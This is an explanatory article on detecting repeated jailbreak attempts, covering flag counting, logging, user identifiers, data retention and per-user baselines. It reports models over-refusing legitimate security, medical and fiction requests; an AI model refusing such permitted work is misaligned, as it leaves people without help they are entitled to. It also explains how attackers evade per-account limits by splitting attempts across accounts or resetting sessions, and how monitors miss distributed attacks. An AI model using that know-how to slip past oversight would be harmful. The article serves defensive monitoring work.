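# Detecting jailbreak campaigns: recognising repeated probing of AI guardrails across users, sessions and sources

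## Why repeated attempts have to be judged together

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can help with many things that their operators prohibit, from writing malware to planning a chemical attack. A guardrail is any measure that stops such a system from giving prohibited help. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to refuse. Others are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses the word only for the separate filters, while *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses it for the model's trained refusals. The broad definition is more useful for detection, because a refusal of either kind may be a sign that somebody asked for something prohibited.

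A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its guardrails. One of the best known, "Do Anything Now", dates from the first months of ChatGPT. CNAS classes it as universal because users could attach the same text to almost any forbidden question and get an answer. Many others are narrow and work for only one or a few requests.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model, often without the user's knowledge. The source of a message may be a network address, a device, a customer's application or an API key (the credential a program uses to call the model). For an injection, however, defenders should look at the document or site that carried the text.

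A single-event filter judges each message or exchange without any memory of earlier ones. If it finds an exchange suspicious, the operator can record a flag, whether or not the filter blocked the answer. One flag is poor evidence about a person. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, deliberately sets its classifiers (smaller AI systems that sort requests into allowed and blocked) to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Many flags therefore fall on innocent people. Ten flags on one subject from one account in an afternoon are stronger evidence, but a single-event filter treats the tenth exchange the same way as the first.

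### One message, one session, many accounts

A campaign is a set of attempts that share an aim or a method, whoever sends them and however many sessions they span. The attempts may share an aim, as when forty differently worded questions all lead to the same toxin. They may also share wording, such as the same text wrapped around unrelated questions, or hundreds of slight variations on a single prompt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives those slight variations as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across multiple requests. People who run campaigns also tend to continue after a refusal, but this is a weak sign because a nurse whose question was wrongly blocked will also rephrase it and try again.

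Records from real attackers include both persistent attempts and risky work split into parts. In August 2026 Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that malicious users had left on computers. In one case an operator who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions kept pressing a model to improve a tool for flooding targets with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had delivered the basic version. Other actors spread risky work over several sessions and files. One gave up on a model with guardrails and finished the job on an uncensored one, where the first model's provider could not have seen the activity. Because the logs come only from people who made the mistake of leaving them behind, they are weak evidence of how common these behaviours are.

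How much of a campaign a defender can see depends on how much material they examine together. The narrowest scope is a single message, perhaps with its answer, which is enough to recognise a blunt request for a nerve agent recipe. The next is a session, which is one continuous conversation or agent run whose context the model does not normally carry into the next. Wang and colleagues treat session-level guardrails, which consider the entire conversation history, as a separate type. They suit cases where a user starts harmlessly and moves towards the prohibited request over a dozen turns. The widest scope covers many sessions or accounts. The model's own context does not help here, so the operator needs stateful detection, which keeps a history of past queries and judges new ones against it.

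Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested how much a monitor misses when it scores one context at a time. They gave AI agents hard exercises from hacking competitions and compared attacks that stayed in a single context with attacks split across accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, the monitor caught essentially all the single-context attacks that had been cut into steps, but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

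In a split attack, each piece may look like ordinary engineering work, whereas a repeated jailbreak usually produces a string of suspicious messages, any one of which might be a mistake. Pooling evidence across accounts can help detect both. The same researchers built a monitor that does this and had colleagues attack it for two months. It also caught standard jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants from one account to the next. However, the background traffic was simulated, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the volume of innocent traffic grew very large.

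Four terms are useful for describing how evidence is pooled. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text so that similar texts get similar or matching codes, which helps an operator recognise variations of a prompt. A baseline is the level and spread of flags, refusals or similar messages that an operator expects from a given user, session or source when nothing is wrong. For example, a poison-control centre will trigger more filters than a recipe site. Account linking means inferring that one actor runs several accounts or that the accounts act together. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent users, sessions or weeks that a detector wrongly marks, and operators have to weigh every gain in sensitivity against it.

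### What a memory of three flags is worth

A numerical example illustrates the value of remembering past attempts. Suppose that an attacker wants one prohibited answer and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding without a flag and a 90% chance of being flagged by the filter, in which case the attacker gets nothing. In the remaining 9% of cases, the attempt fails unnoticed, for example because the model gives a vague and useless reply.

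Against a filter with no memory, the attacker simply keeps going. All of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A filter that lets through one attempt in a hundred is strong against someone who tries once. But if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 95% after 300 attempts, so the filter mostly delays someone who can spend an evening trying.

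Now let the operator close the account at its third flag. Unnoticed failures bring the attacker no nearer to success or to closure, so they drop out of the calculation. That leaves the 91% of attempts that end in a success or a flag, and among those the share of flags is 0.90/0.91, or about 98.9%. The attacker loses if three flags arrive before any success. The chance of winning is therefore

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.90}{0.91}\right)^{3} \approx 3.3\%.$$

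Keeping a record of what the filter has already flagged cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 19, without any improvement to the filter itself.

In this calculation, the attacker's chance of succeeding before closure depends on the ratio of successes to flags. If the filter flagged only 45% of attempts and 54% failed unnoticed, a single attempt would still have a 1% chance of success, but the attacker's chance before closure would nearly double, to 6.4%. Recording a flag is therefore worthwhile even when the model would have refused the attempt anyway.

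The weakness of this limit is that it applies to each account separately. An attacker with 30 accounts that the operator has not linked can receive 90 flags before the last account closes, so the chance of a successful jailbreak is $1 - (0.90/0.91)^{90}$, again about 63%. This matches the first figure because, at a 90% flag rate, an account lasts a little over three attempts, so 30 accounts allow roughly 100 attempts, the same number the attacker had when the operator wasn't counting flags. If the operator linked the accounts and applied the three-flag limit to the whole group, the chance would drop back to 3.3%.

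### When one attempt affects the next

Repeated attempts are not independent, although assuming that they are makes the arithmetic easy. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

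The success rate flattens even more sharply for the next model in the line, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that, with the model working through a graphical interface and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth. In a constrained coding environment, the same kind of attack failed 200 times out of 200. These percentages come from injections against older models, so they do not transfer to jailbreaks of current systems. The likely reason for the flattening still applies, which is that some attacks hardly ever work against a given target, so repeating them adds little.

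Persistence still helps attackers. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

Memory helps less when an attacker's attempts tend to fail together, as a variant of the worked example shows. In it, one attacker in ten has a method that succeeds 10% of the time and is flagged the other 90%. The other nine have methods that never work; the filter flags 90% of their attempts and the rest fail unnoticed. Averaged over all ten attackers, a single attempt still has a 1% success rate and a 90% flag rate. But the average chance of a success within 100 attempts is only about 10%, because nine of the ten attackers can never succeed. Closing accounts at the third flag lowers it to 2.7%. Memory therefore cuts the chance of success by a factor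 of a little under four instead of 19, and an operator who estimated the benefit from average rates alone would overstate it badly.

Correlation between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a formula that assumes a fixed 1% chance of success per attempt understates the danger of a long run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI safeguards, reported an extreme case in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* in February 2026. An automated search got past two deployed filters after roughly 660,000 and 800,000 queries, using accounts exempt from bans. The institute recommended monitoring across traffic.

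### What single-event filters do best

The single-event filter is still useful. It can stop an answer before the user has read it, while a detector that waits for a pattern may find one only after an attempt has worked. It can also catch the first attempt, when there is no pattern to find. And it needs no stored history, which matters to customers who do not want their prompts kept.

A good filter also makes campaigns easier to detect, because it makes them longer. If the success rate per attempt in the worked example fell from 1% to 0.1% with the same rate of flags, the chance of success within 100 attempts would fall from 63% to just under 10%. Under the three-flag rule, it would be about 0.3%. The attacker would trigger far more flags for each success.

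*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that is one of the strongest of this kind. A probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing its answer. The probe is little more than a weighted sum of the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads and writes. When the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier that needs more computation also reads the exchange, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Because the classifier sees the question and answer together, it is better placed to recognise an answer that would look harmless alone. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so the filter adds roughly 1% to the computation, according to Anthropic.

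For one month, from December 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores messages without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% reported for the original version a year earlier. The researchers also had testers spend an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system, making about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would have done this for all eight.

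These results are very good, but there is still a case for judging attempts together. The one serious breach took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. The filter presumably flagged many of these, and an operator who had been counting them would have had most of the 30 hours to step in. The trial also didn't settle how well the system withstands heavier effort. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

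Even a flag rate of 0.05% would leave the operator of a service that handles ten million queries a day with 5,000 daily flags to interpret. If innocent traffic drew flags at that rate, a customer's application that sent 10,000 harmless messages would collect five on average and would probably lose its account under the three-flag rule. Counting flags alone is too crude for busy customers, even if it works well in an example with one attacker.

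In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it suspects perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any provider, and that it therefore combines its safeguards with monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. Such monitoring requires records of past exchanges. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most organisations that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing.

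## What to record, and how to tie it to a user, a session and a source

Campaign detection can use only what the operator's systems recorded at the time. A useful record covers one exchange, meaning the prompt and whatever the model or filter returned. Microsoft advises developers who run OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud to log an ID for each request and session, the end user's ID, the network address, the application's name, the length of the response and whether the exchange passed the content filter. It suggests storing the prompt's first 80 characters and a hash, a short code computed from the text that is hard to turn back into the text, instead of the full prompt.

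Most of this carries over, but a defender looking for campaigns needs to record more. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single character changes, so it finds only exact repeats. The record should also hold a fingerprint that can match near-copies. Eighty characters may capture only the opening of a long jailbreak and not the question at the end. A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the exchange came to the threshold.

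| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time | Spotting bursts, pauses and machine-like pacing |
| Score from each filter, with the filter's version and threshold | Adding up weak signals, and comparing weeks before and after a change of threshold |
| Outcome: answered, refused by the model, blocked by a filter or cut off partway | Separating failed attempts from successful ones |
| Fingerprints of the prompt and the answer | Matching variations of one attempt |
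| Session, account and end-user ID | Building one person's history |
| API key and customer application | Separating one customer's traffic from another's |
| Network address and device data | Linking accounts |
| Origin of each document the model read | Tracing injected text to where it came from |

Operators can easily overlook the last field, but it matters for prompt injections. If fifty employees open the same poisoned web page one morning and the log holds only their names, they look like fifty people attacking the assistant. Including the page's address in each record lets operators trace all fifty cases to the same source.

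### Keeping the failures

Refused and blocked exchanges matter most, because they contain most of the evidence of a campaign. In the previous section's example, an attacker who needs 100 attempts for one success leaves about 90 flags, nine vague replies and one useful answer. A log of delivered answers alone would contain only about ten records, nine of which would look unremarkable.

Operators can lose the other 90 by accident if a filter stops a prompt before it reaches the model, because the software that runs the model never handles the request and so never logs it. It is safer to open a record when the request arrives and complete it when the exchange ends. The record should also show how much of an answer the user received. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI warns customers with zero-retention agreements that an error may arrive while an answer is already streaming.

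Most logging software counts a model's own refusals as normal responses because they are written in ordinary prose. To label them, the operator has to run a classifier over the model's answers.

Operators also tend to discard evidence of near misses. Suppose a filter blocks anything scoring above 0.8, and one user sends twelve messages scoring between 0.70 and 0.79. A log of verdicts alone would show twelve passes, just as it would for twelve harmless messages. Logging the scores preserves the difference, and the scores remain comparable if the operator later moves the threshold. Where a second classifier reads only part of the traffic, as in the Anthropic filter described earlier, the log must distinguish a low second score from a missing one. Small developers can get scores too. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says they can request moderation scores together with the generated text.

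### Who is behind the request

A consumer chat service identifies users by account, and may also hold a payment method, a device type and a list of network addresses. Even so, one person can open ten accounts, and a family can share one. OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further. Each requirement makes it harder for an attacker to open new accounts, but it also turns away honest people who lack the document or don't want to hand it over.

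Staff sign in to a company's internal assistant with a work account, which should make them easier to identify. But the assistant often calls the model with one shared credential, so the employee's name stays in the assistant's own system and doesn't appear in the security team's alerts. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security monitoring product, lets developers attach the end user's identity, network address and application to each call. The security team can then group alerts by employee, or check whether odd behaviour is normal for that application.

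A verified name may belong to someone whose credentials were stolen. Anthropic reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that some of the misuse that led to its new safeguards involved stolen enterprise credentials. A sudden change of device or network under a familiar name is one sign of such theft, so both are worth recording.

The problem is hardest for a model provider that sells access through an API. It sees a customer's key, which may be used by one engineer or by a million users of a homework app. Unless the customer passes on something that distinguishes these users, the provider cannot build a history for any of them.

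### OpenAI's safety identifier

OpenAI's API has a field for this purpose, `safety_identifier`, in which the developer sends a stable ID for the end user with every request. OpenAI asks developers to hash the user's email address or internal ID first so that no personal information leaves the application. For visitors who have not logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead. OpenAI recommends the field for products in which individual people interact with a model, but does not require it.

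The identifier doesn't carry over between APIs or sessions. An application that sends it with text requests must also send the same value with each image request and whenever it creates or connects a live voice session. If the developer omits it from image requests, for example, someone who probes both the text and image models will appear to the provider as one known user and one unknown user.

A plain hash of an email address gives weak protection, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Adding a secret key that only the application holds prevents this. Two applications with different keys will also send different hashes for the same person, so the provider can't follow that person from one application to another. This protects privacy but makes it harder to link accounts.

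Suppose a homework app sends 20,000 messages a day without user identifiers, and the filter flags 0.05% of them, or ten. One evening a single user makes 40 jailbreak attempts, and the filter flags 36. The provider sees the app's daily flags rise from ten to 46 but cannot tell whether one student or thirty were responsible. With identifiers, it would see one user with 36 flags in 40 messages and ten stray flags among everyone else. OpenAI may then suspend only that user, whereas without identifiers it may suspend the customer's whole organisation.

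For a large customer, the same omission hides the attacker. An app that sends two million messages a day would draw about 1,000 flags on an ordinary day, so the attacker's 36 extra flags would fall within the normal variation.

### How identity breaks, and how to notice

Offices, universities and mobile networks commonly put many people behind one network address, so counting flags by address makes unrelated users look like one attacker. The usual sign of a shared address is dozens of accounts on unrelated subjects, none with more than one or two flags. A phone's address also changes as it moves from home to work. Addresses are therefore useful as supporting evidence that accounts are linked, but they don't reliably identify a user.

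*Identifiers that reset.* Some applications send a new random string as the user identifier with each session, or even each request. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, tells developers to avoid this in its guide *User Tracking*. Under the three-flag rule, someone who opens a new session after every second flag would never reach the limit. Operators can detect the problem by checking how many of last week's identifiers came back this week. If an app has regular users but almost none of its identifiers return, the identifiers are probably tracking sessions instead of users.

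A reseller or gateway may pool many people under one key. OpenRouter warns that requests without a user ID share a single account-level identity when they reach the provider, so a block that one person triggers can affect the whole account. Signs of pooling include activity around the clock, many languages and hundreds of unrelated sets of application instructions under one identity.

Passing identifiers to a model provider also takes care. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, its gateway puts the same value into whichever field the provider uses, such as `metadata.user_id` for Anthropic's models. It does not do this for every kind of request, and on one interface it truncates values longer than 64 characters. If an application builds its IDs from a long company name followed by a user number, truncation could remove the number that distinguishes one user from another.

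This kind of failure can also be silent. *AI Gateway*, a user's bug report on Vercel's community forum, describes an identifier that exceeded OpenAI's limit of 64 characters. OpenAI rejected the request, but the gateway resent it under its own credential and returned a normal answer, so the customer noticed nothing. The report concerns a billing problem, but the same fault would corrupt a provider's record of who sent each request. SHA-256, a common type of hash, is exactly 64 characters long in its usual written form, so adding a prefix would exceed the limit.

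An operator that finds full logging too expensive may keep a random tenth of its records. If a user has 20 flags, the chance that at least three survive the sampling is about 32%, so the three-flag rule would miss that user about two times in three. Matching suffers more, because both records in a matching pair survive only 1% of the time. It is better to keep every flagged, refused or near-threshold exchange and sample only the rest, with exact daily totals for each user so that rates remain correct. Comparing the number of log records with the number of billed requests will reveal missing logs.

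Storage cost is a weak reason to discard records that leave out the text of prompts and answers. If each record takes one kilobyte, a service with ten million exchanges a day needs about 300 gigabytes to store a month of them. The text takes far more space, particularly when agents read long documents, and it is also the sensitive part.

### How much text to keep

Keeping the text of prompts for a while lets defenders who learn of a new jailbreak search for earlier uses of it. It also helps human reviewers, who often need the exact wording to tell a worried nurse from a poisoner. But prompts contain patient notes, unreleased source code and legal advice, which makes a store of them attractive to thieves and litigants.

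Instead of full conversations, a provider can keep scores and counts, fingerprints, or summaries. Scores and counts reveal little about a person and take up almost no space. Fingerprints preserve similarity of wording but lose the meaning, while summaries keep most of the meaning and lose most of the wording. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes condensing individual interactions into summaries, then analysing the summaries together to find behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. This method suits a campaign in which forty differently worded questions lead to one toxin. It is less suited to detecting a repeated template, because the summary discards the template. A careless summary can also still contain private details, such as a patient's name.

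By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs under a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI may still limit one of these customers' users once suspicious activity passes a threshold, so it presumably keeps some count of that activity without keeping the text. That count is enough to apply a rule that acts after three flags, but not to recognise that forty requests are rewordings of one question.

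### The Fable 5 terms and the objections to them

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which began with Claude Fable 5, also applies on other companies' cloud platforms. AWS enforces it by returning an error when an account set to zero retention calls a model that requires storage. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

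Some data can be kept longer than 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the June version of the terms, allowed longer storage for data in a safety investigation or where the law required it. In the current version, the safety exception applies to data that automated systems have flagged. Kanchwala (2026), in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, put the limit for flagged inputs at two years. This makes sense for campaign detection, because suspicious exchanges are kept longer than innocent ones, but it also means that an innocent customer whose work often triggers filters will have their most sensitive material kept longest.

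Anthropic expected customers to resist its data retention approach. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a company risk report that called it "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". According to Kanchwala, Microsoft stopped its employees from using Fable 5 in their internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that adding a company that holds their data means notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so even a carefully chosen Anthropic reviewer would be the wrong person to read them.

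OpenAI took advantage of the discontent in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Under this approach, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's reasons for looking beyond single interactions include repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts, so the two rivals agree that some record of past interactions is necessary. Their terms are also closer than the announcement suggests, because OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models and to keep their content encrypted on its own infrastructure.

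Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and they pay for the storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, and alerts go to the customer's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in November and that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

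A 30-day minimum retention period is still the default for every model listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which now includes Fable 5.2, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but only as a temporary step towards the new system. Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) correctly objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that where a mandatory copy is stored is a separate question from whether one exists. A company that must not create a copy at all gains nothing from storing it itself. For most other companies, who holds the copy seems to have been the main obstacle.

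Customer-held storage also makes detection harder. A category and a severity are not enough to tell whether two customers received the same jailbreak, so a campaign that spreads across several organisations may look like a minor incident in each. Sharing fingerprints between customers could help, if they agreed to it. The arrangement also relies on the customer being honest and attentive, because its staff investigate the alert.

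### What EU data-protection law asks for

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed retention period. An operator therefore needs a reason for each field it records. Matching slow campaigns might justify keeping fingerprints for several months, but the possibility of some future use would not justify keeping every prompt for years.

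Under the GDPR, a hashed ID is still personal data for an application that holds the additional information needed to link it to a person. The GDPR calls such data pseudonymised. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Single Resolution Board that the same data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A model provider that receives user IDs only as keyed hashes might rely on this ruling for the IDs, but hardly for the prompts, because people often name themselves in them.

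Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their behaviour and reliability. Keeping a baseline and a running suspicion score for each user almost certainly counts as profiling. This is allowed if the operator has a legal basis, which would usually be its legitimate interest in security. The GDPR's preamble recognises that interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Users can object, and the operator must then show compelling grounds to continue. Prompts about health, religion or sex life come under stricter rules, which is a good reason to build baselines from filter scores instead of a list of each user's topics. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, which may include closing an account.

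Separate retention periods for different fields fit these rules better than one period for everything. An operator might delete ordinary text after 30 days, keep scores and fingerprints for six months, and hold flagged text only while an investigation is open. But if the operator discovers a slow campaign in its fourth month, the fingerprints will still connect the attempts, while a reviewer may no longer be able to read the first ones.

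## Setting a normal level for each user, session and source

Three flags in a week may be alarming from one user and ordinary from another, so an operator needs a baseline for each user. The baseline can cover flags, refusals, rewordings sent after a refusal, and messages that nearly duplicate an earlier one.

Operators should count flags, refusals and near-duplicates per message, because users who send more messages draw more flags. It makes more sense to count rewordings per refusal. A user who is never refused has nothing to reword, so rewordings per message would mostly repeat what the refusal rate already measures.

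Security teams have long compared the behaviour of people and devices with their own past behaviour, a practice called user and entity behaviour analytics. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a typical design, which records when an identity first uses a device or application and measures how far the volume of activity is from its usual level. The design also applies an Isolation Forest to hourly summaries that include refusals. This algorithm looks for records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a user's past interactions, other users' interactions and background information about the user as possible inputs for detecting misuse of AI models, but gives privacy, inconvenience to users and cost as reasons to use only some of them.

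### Why one threshold for everybody fails

Many monitoring tools still set one limit for all users. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024), a ready-made rule for customers of Amazon's Bedrock model service, raises an alert once a user has more than one violation. Elastic lists honest misunderstandings and overly strict policies as causes of false alarms. In *Part 3*, a post on a Microsoft security blog, singhabhi (2025) suggests alerting after three content-filter violations by one user within an hour, or after three injection attempts from one network address within ten minutes. The query printed for the second rule counts over a whole day, so a busy office sharing one address would reach the limit much more easily.

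*Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes a feature that gives each user an abuse score, then flags either everyone above a threshold or the N highest scorers. The second option always flags N users, even in a week when nobody is attacking.

Suppose that a filter flags 0.05% of benign queries, the rate Anthropic measured for its newer filter, and that a user sends 200 queries a week. The expected number of flags is 0.1 a week. If every user has this same rate and flags arrive independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of three or more flags is

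$$1 - e^{-0.1}\left(1 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.000155,$$

or about 155 innocent users per million. A limit of three flags a week looks very safe.

Now suppose that each user has a different rate, and that these rates follow a gamma distribution with the same mean of 0.1 and a shape of 0.1. With a shape this small, the top tenth of users draw about 80% of the flags, while the median user would wait more than thirty years for one. Under this model, about 7,500 innocent users per million draw three or more flags in a week, 48 times the Poisson figure of 155. An operator who relied on the Poisson figure might mistake most of the surplus for attackers. Elastic's limit of more than one violation, applied over a week, would wrongly mark about 2% of users.

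Operators can estimate the gamma model's shape from their own records by dividing the square of the mean weekly count by the difference between the variance and the mean. Here the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.2, so the shape is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. Under the Poisson model, the variance would equal the mean. Flags also arrive in clusters, because a person whose question trips a filter often asks a follow-up on the same subject. Alarm rates on real chat logs can therefore be higher than either model predicts.

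### Who trips filters innocently

Security staff often trigger filters because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts that student teams sent while defending live systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 43.8% of those about system hardening and none of those about log analysis. These were 2024 models, and the researchers counted vague or deflecting answers as refusals, so the percentages won't apply exactly to current systems. The variation between tasks is more useful, because it means that two members of the same security team could have very different baselines.

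Clinicians also run into refusals. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refused ten of 610 mental health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports far higher rates, with the model refusing between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions on five of eight medical benchmarks. Benchmark questions are harder and more technical than everyday ones, but a medical researcher might well ask similar questions all week. Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which hospitals use to build chatbots, nonetheless blocks an end user who sends several problematic prompts in a short period, and the block stays until somebody lifts it.

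Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to publication. They found that about a third of the English conversations asked for fiction. Automated classifiers had labelled 35% of the fiction conversations toxic, compared with about 7% of the rest. The most active 2% of fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. WildChat required no account and may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits, so fiction conversations on an ordinary service are probably less toxic and less concentrated among a few users.

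Each user's normal level should be set separately by subject, so that a novelist's flags for erotic fiction don't excuse other kinds of flag. In *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. Someone with twenty flags for erotic fiction and a first flag for nerve agents should be treated as a new user on the second subject. Sorting flags only into weapons, hacking and everything else allows this without creating a record of anyone's sexual interests.

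### Moving from the population's rate to the user's own

One remedy is to start every user at the population's average and adjust as evidence comes in. With the gamma model above, the expected number of flags a week is

$$\frac{0.1 + \text{flags so far}}{1 + \text{weeks observed}}.$$

The starting values act like one week of observation in which the user drew 0.1 flags. The user's own record has the same weight as the population average after one real week, and 90% of the weight after nine. For people whose use varies, the operator can replace the number of weeks with the number of messages divided by 200, so that time away doesn't lower a user's estimated flag rate.

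Someone with 20 flags in 40 weeks has an expected rate of 20.1/41, or 0.49 a week. The probability of a given count next week also has to allow for uncertainty about the true rate, which is large for a newcomer and much smaller after 40 weeks. The same two flags then have very different meanings:

| User's record | Expected flags a week | Chance of two or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.10 | 2% |
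| 40 weeks, 20 flags | 0.49 | 9% |
| 40 weeks, no flags | 0.002 | 0.003% |

Two flags barely merit review for the user in the second row, but they are unexpected for the user in the third. Somebody may have stolen that account, or its owner may have changed jobs or started writing a crime novel. The formula assumes that a user's underlying rate stays constant, so it exaggerates how unlikely such changes are.

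The operator can set each user's limit so that all users have a similar false-alarm rate. If the target is below 1% a week, a newcomer's limit is three flags, which innocent newcomers reach in 0.75% of weeks. The user with 20 flags in 40 weeks would reach three in 1.5% of weeks, which gives a roughly even chance of a false alarm over a year. Raising that user's limit to four lowers the weekly rate to 0.2%.

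### Rewording and escalation within a session

A weekly total can hide a burst of attempts within one conversation, so sessions need baselines too. The simplest session baseline is how often users reword a request after a refusal. Innocent users also do this, and an honest defender who rewords a request may well get the help they need. In Campbell and colleagues' tests, models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authority to do the work, and removing the mention lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%.

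A refused request may work when it is sent again unchanged. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took benign prompts that models had refused and sent each one four more times. Most refusals held, but a meaningful share did not. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how the researchers treated answers on which their two AI judges disagreed. The range is too wide to support a precise baseline, but it shows that retrying is sometimes sensible.

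Suppose that 40% of innocent users reword after each refusal and that the system refuses every new version. About 1% will then reach five rewordings. If a service wrongly refuses a first request in 5,000 sessions a day, an alert at five rewordings would flag about 50 innocent users a day, which is probably too many for automatic closure but few enough for a reviewer to look at.

User dissatisfaction is also weak evidence of an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages in ordinary conversations often contain negative feedback, so an operator should count only corrections that follow a refusal or a flag, rather than every message telling the model to try again.

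Near-duplicate prompts need the same care. Gupta and colleagues describe one WildChat user who kept revising a time-travel story about a news editor, in more than 30 similar conversations. Other users requested variations of the same story for months. A program that compared only wording would have difficulty telling these prompts from a stream of jailbreak variations. A campaign usually differs in that its near-duplicates follow refusals or draw flags, so the baseline should measure near-duplicates, refusals and flags together.

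A conversation escalates when its requests move towards prohibited material. One way to measure escalation is to compare filter scores in the last few turns with those in the first few. But long conversations have more opportunities to produce a high score. If an innocent turn has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.7, the chance of at least one such score is about 3% in three turns and 26% in thirty.

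In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented conversations as paths through a space in which nearby points have similar meanings. Their classifiers separated attacks from ordinary conversations almost perfectly, but mostly because one of the features was the number of turns. In WildChat, 3.7% of conversations ran beyond ten turns, so a detector that had learned only to recognise length would flag about 37,000 conversations in every million. Operators can avoid this by comparing each session with others of similar length.

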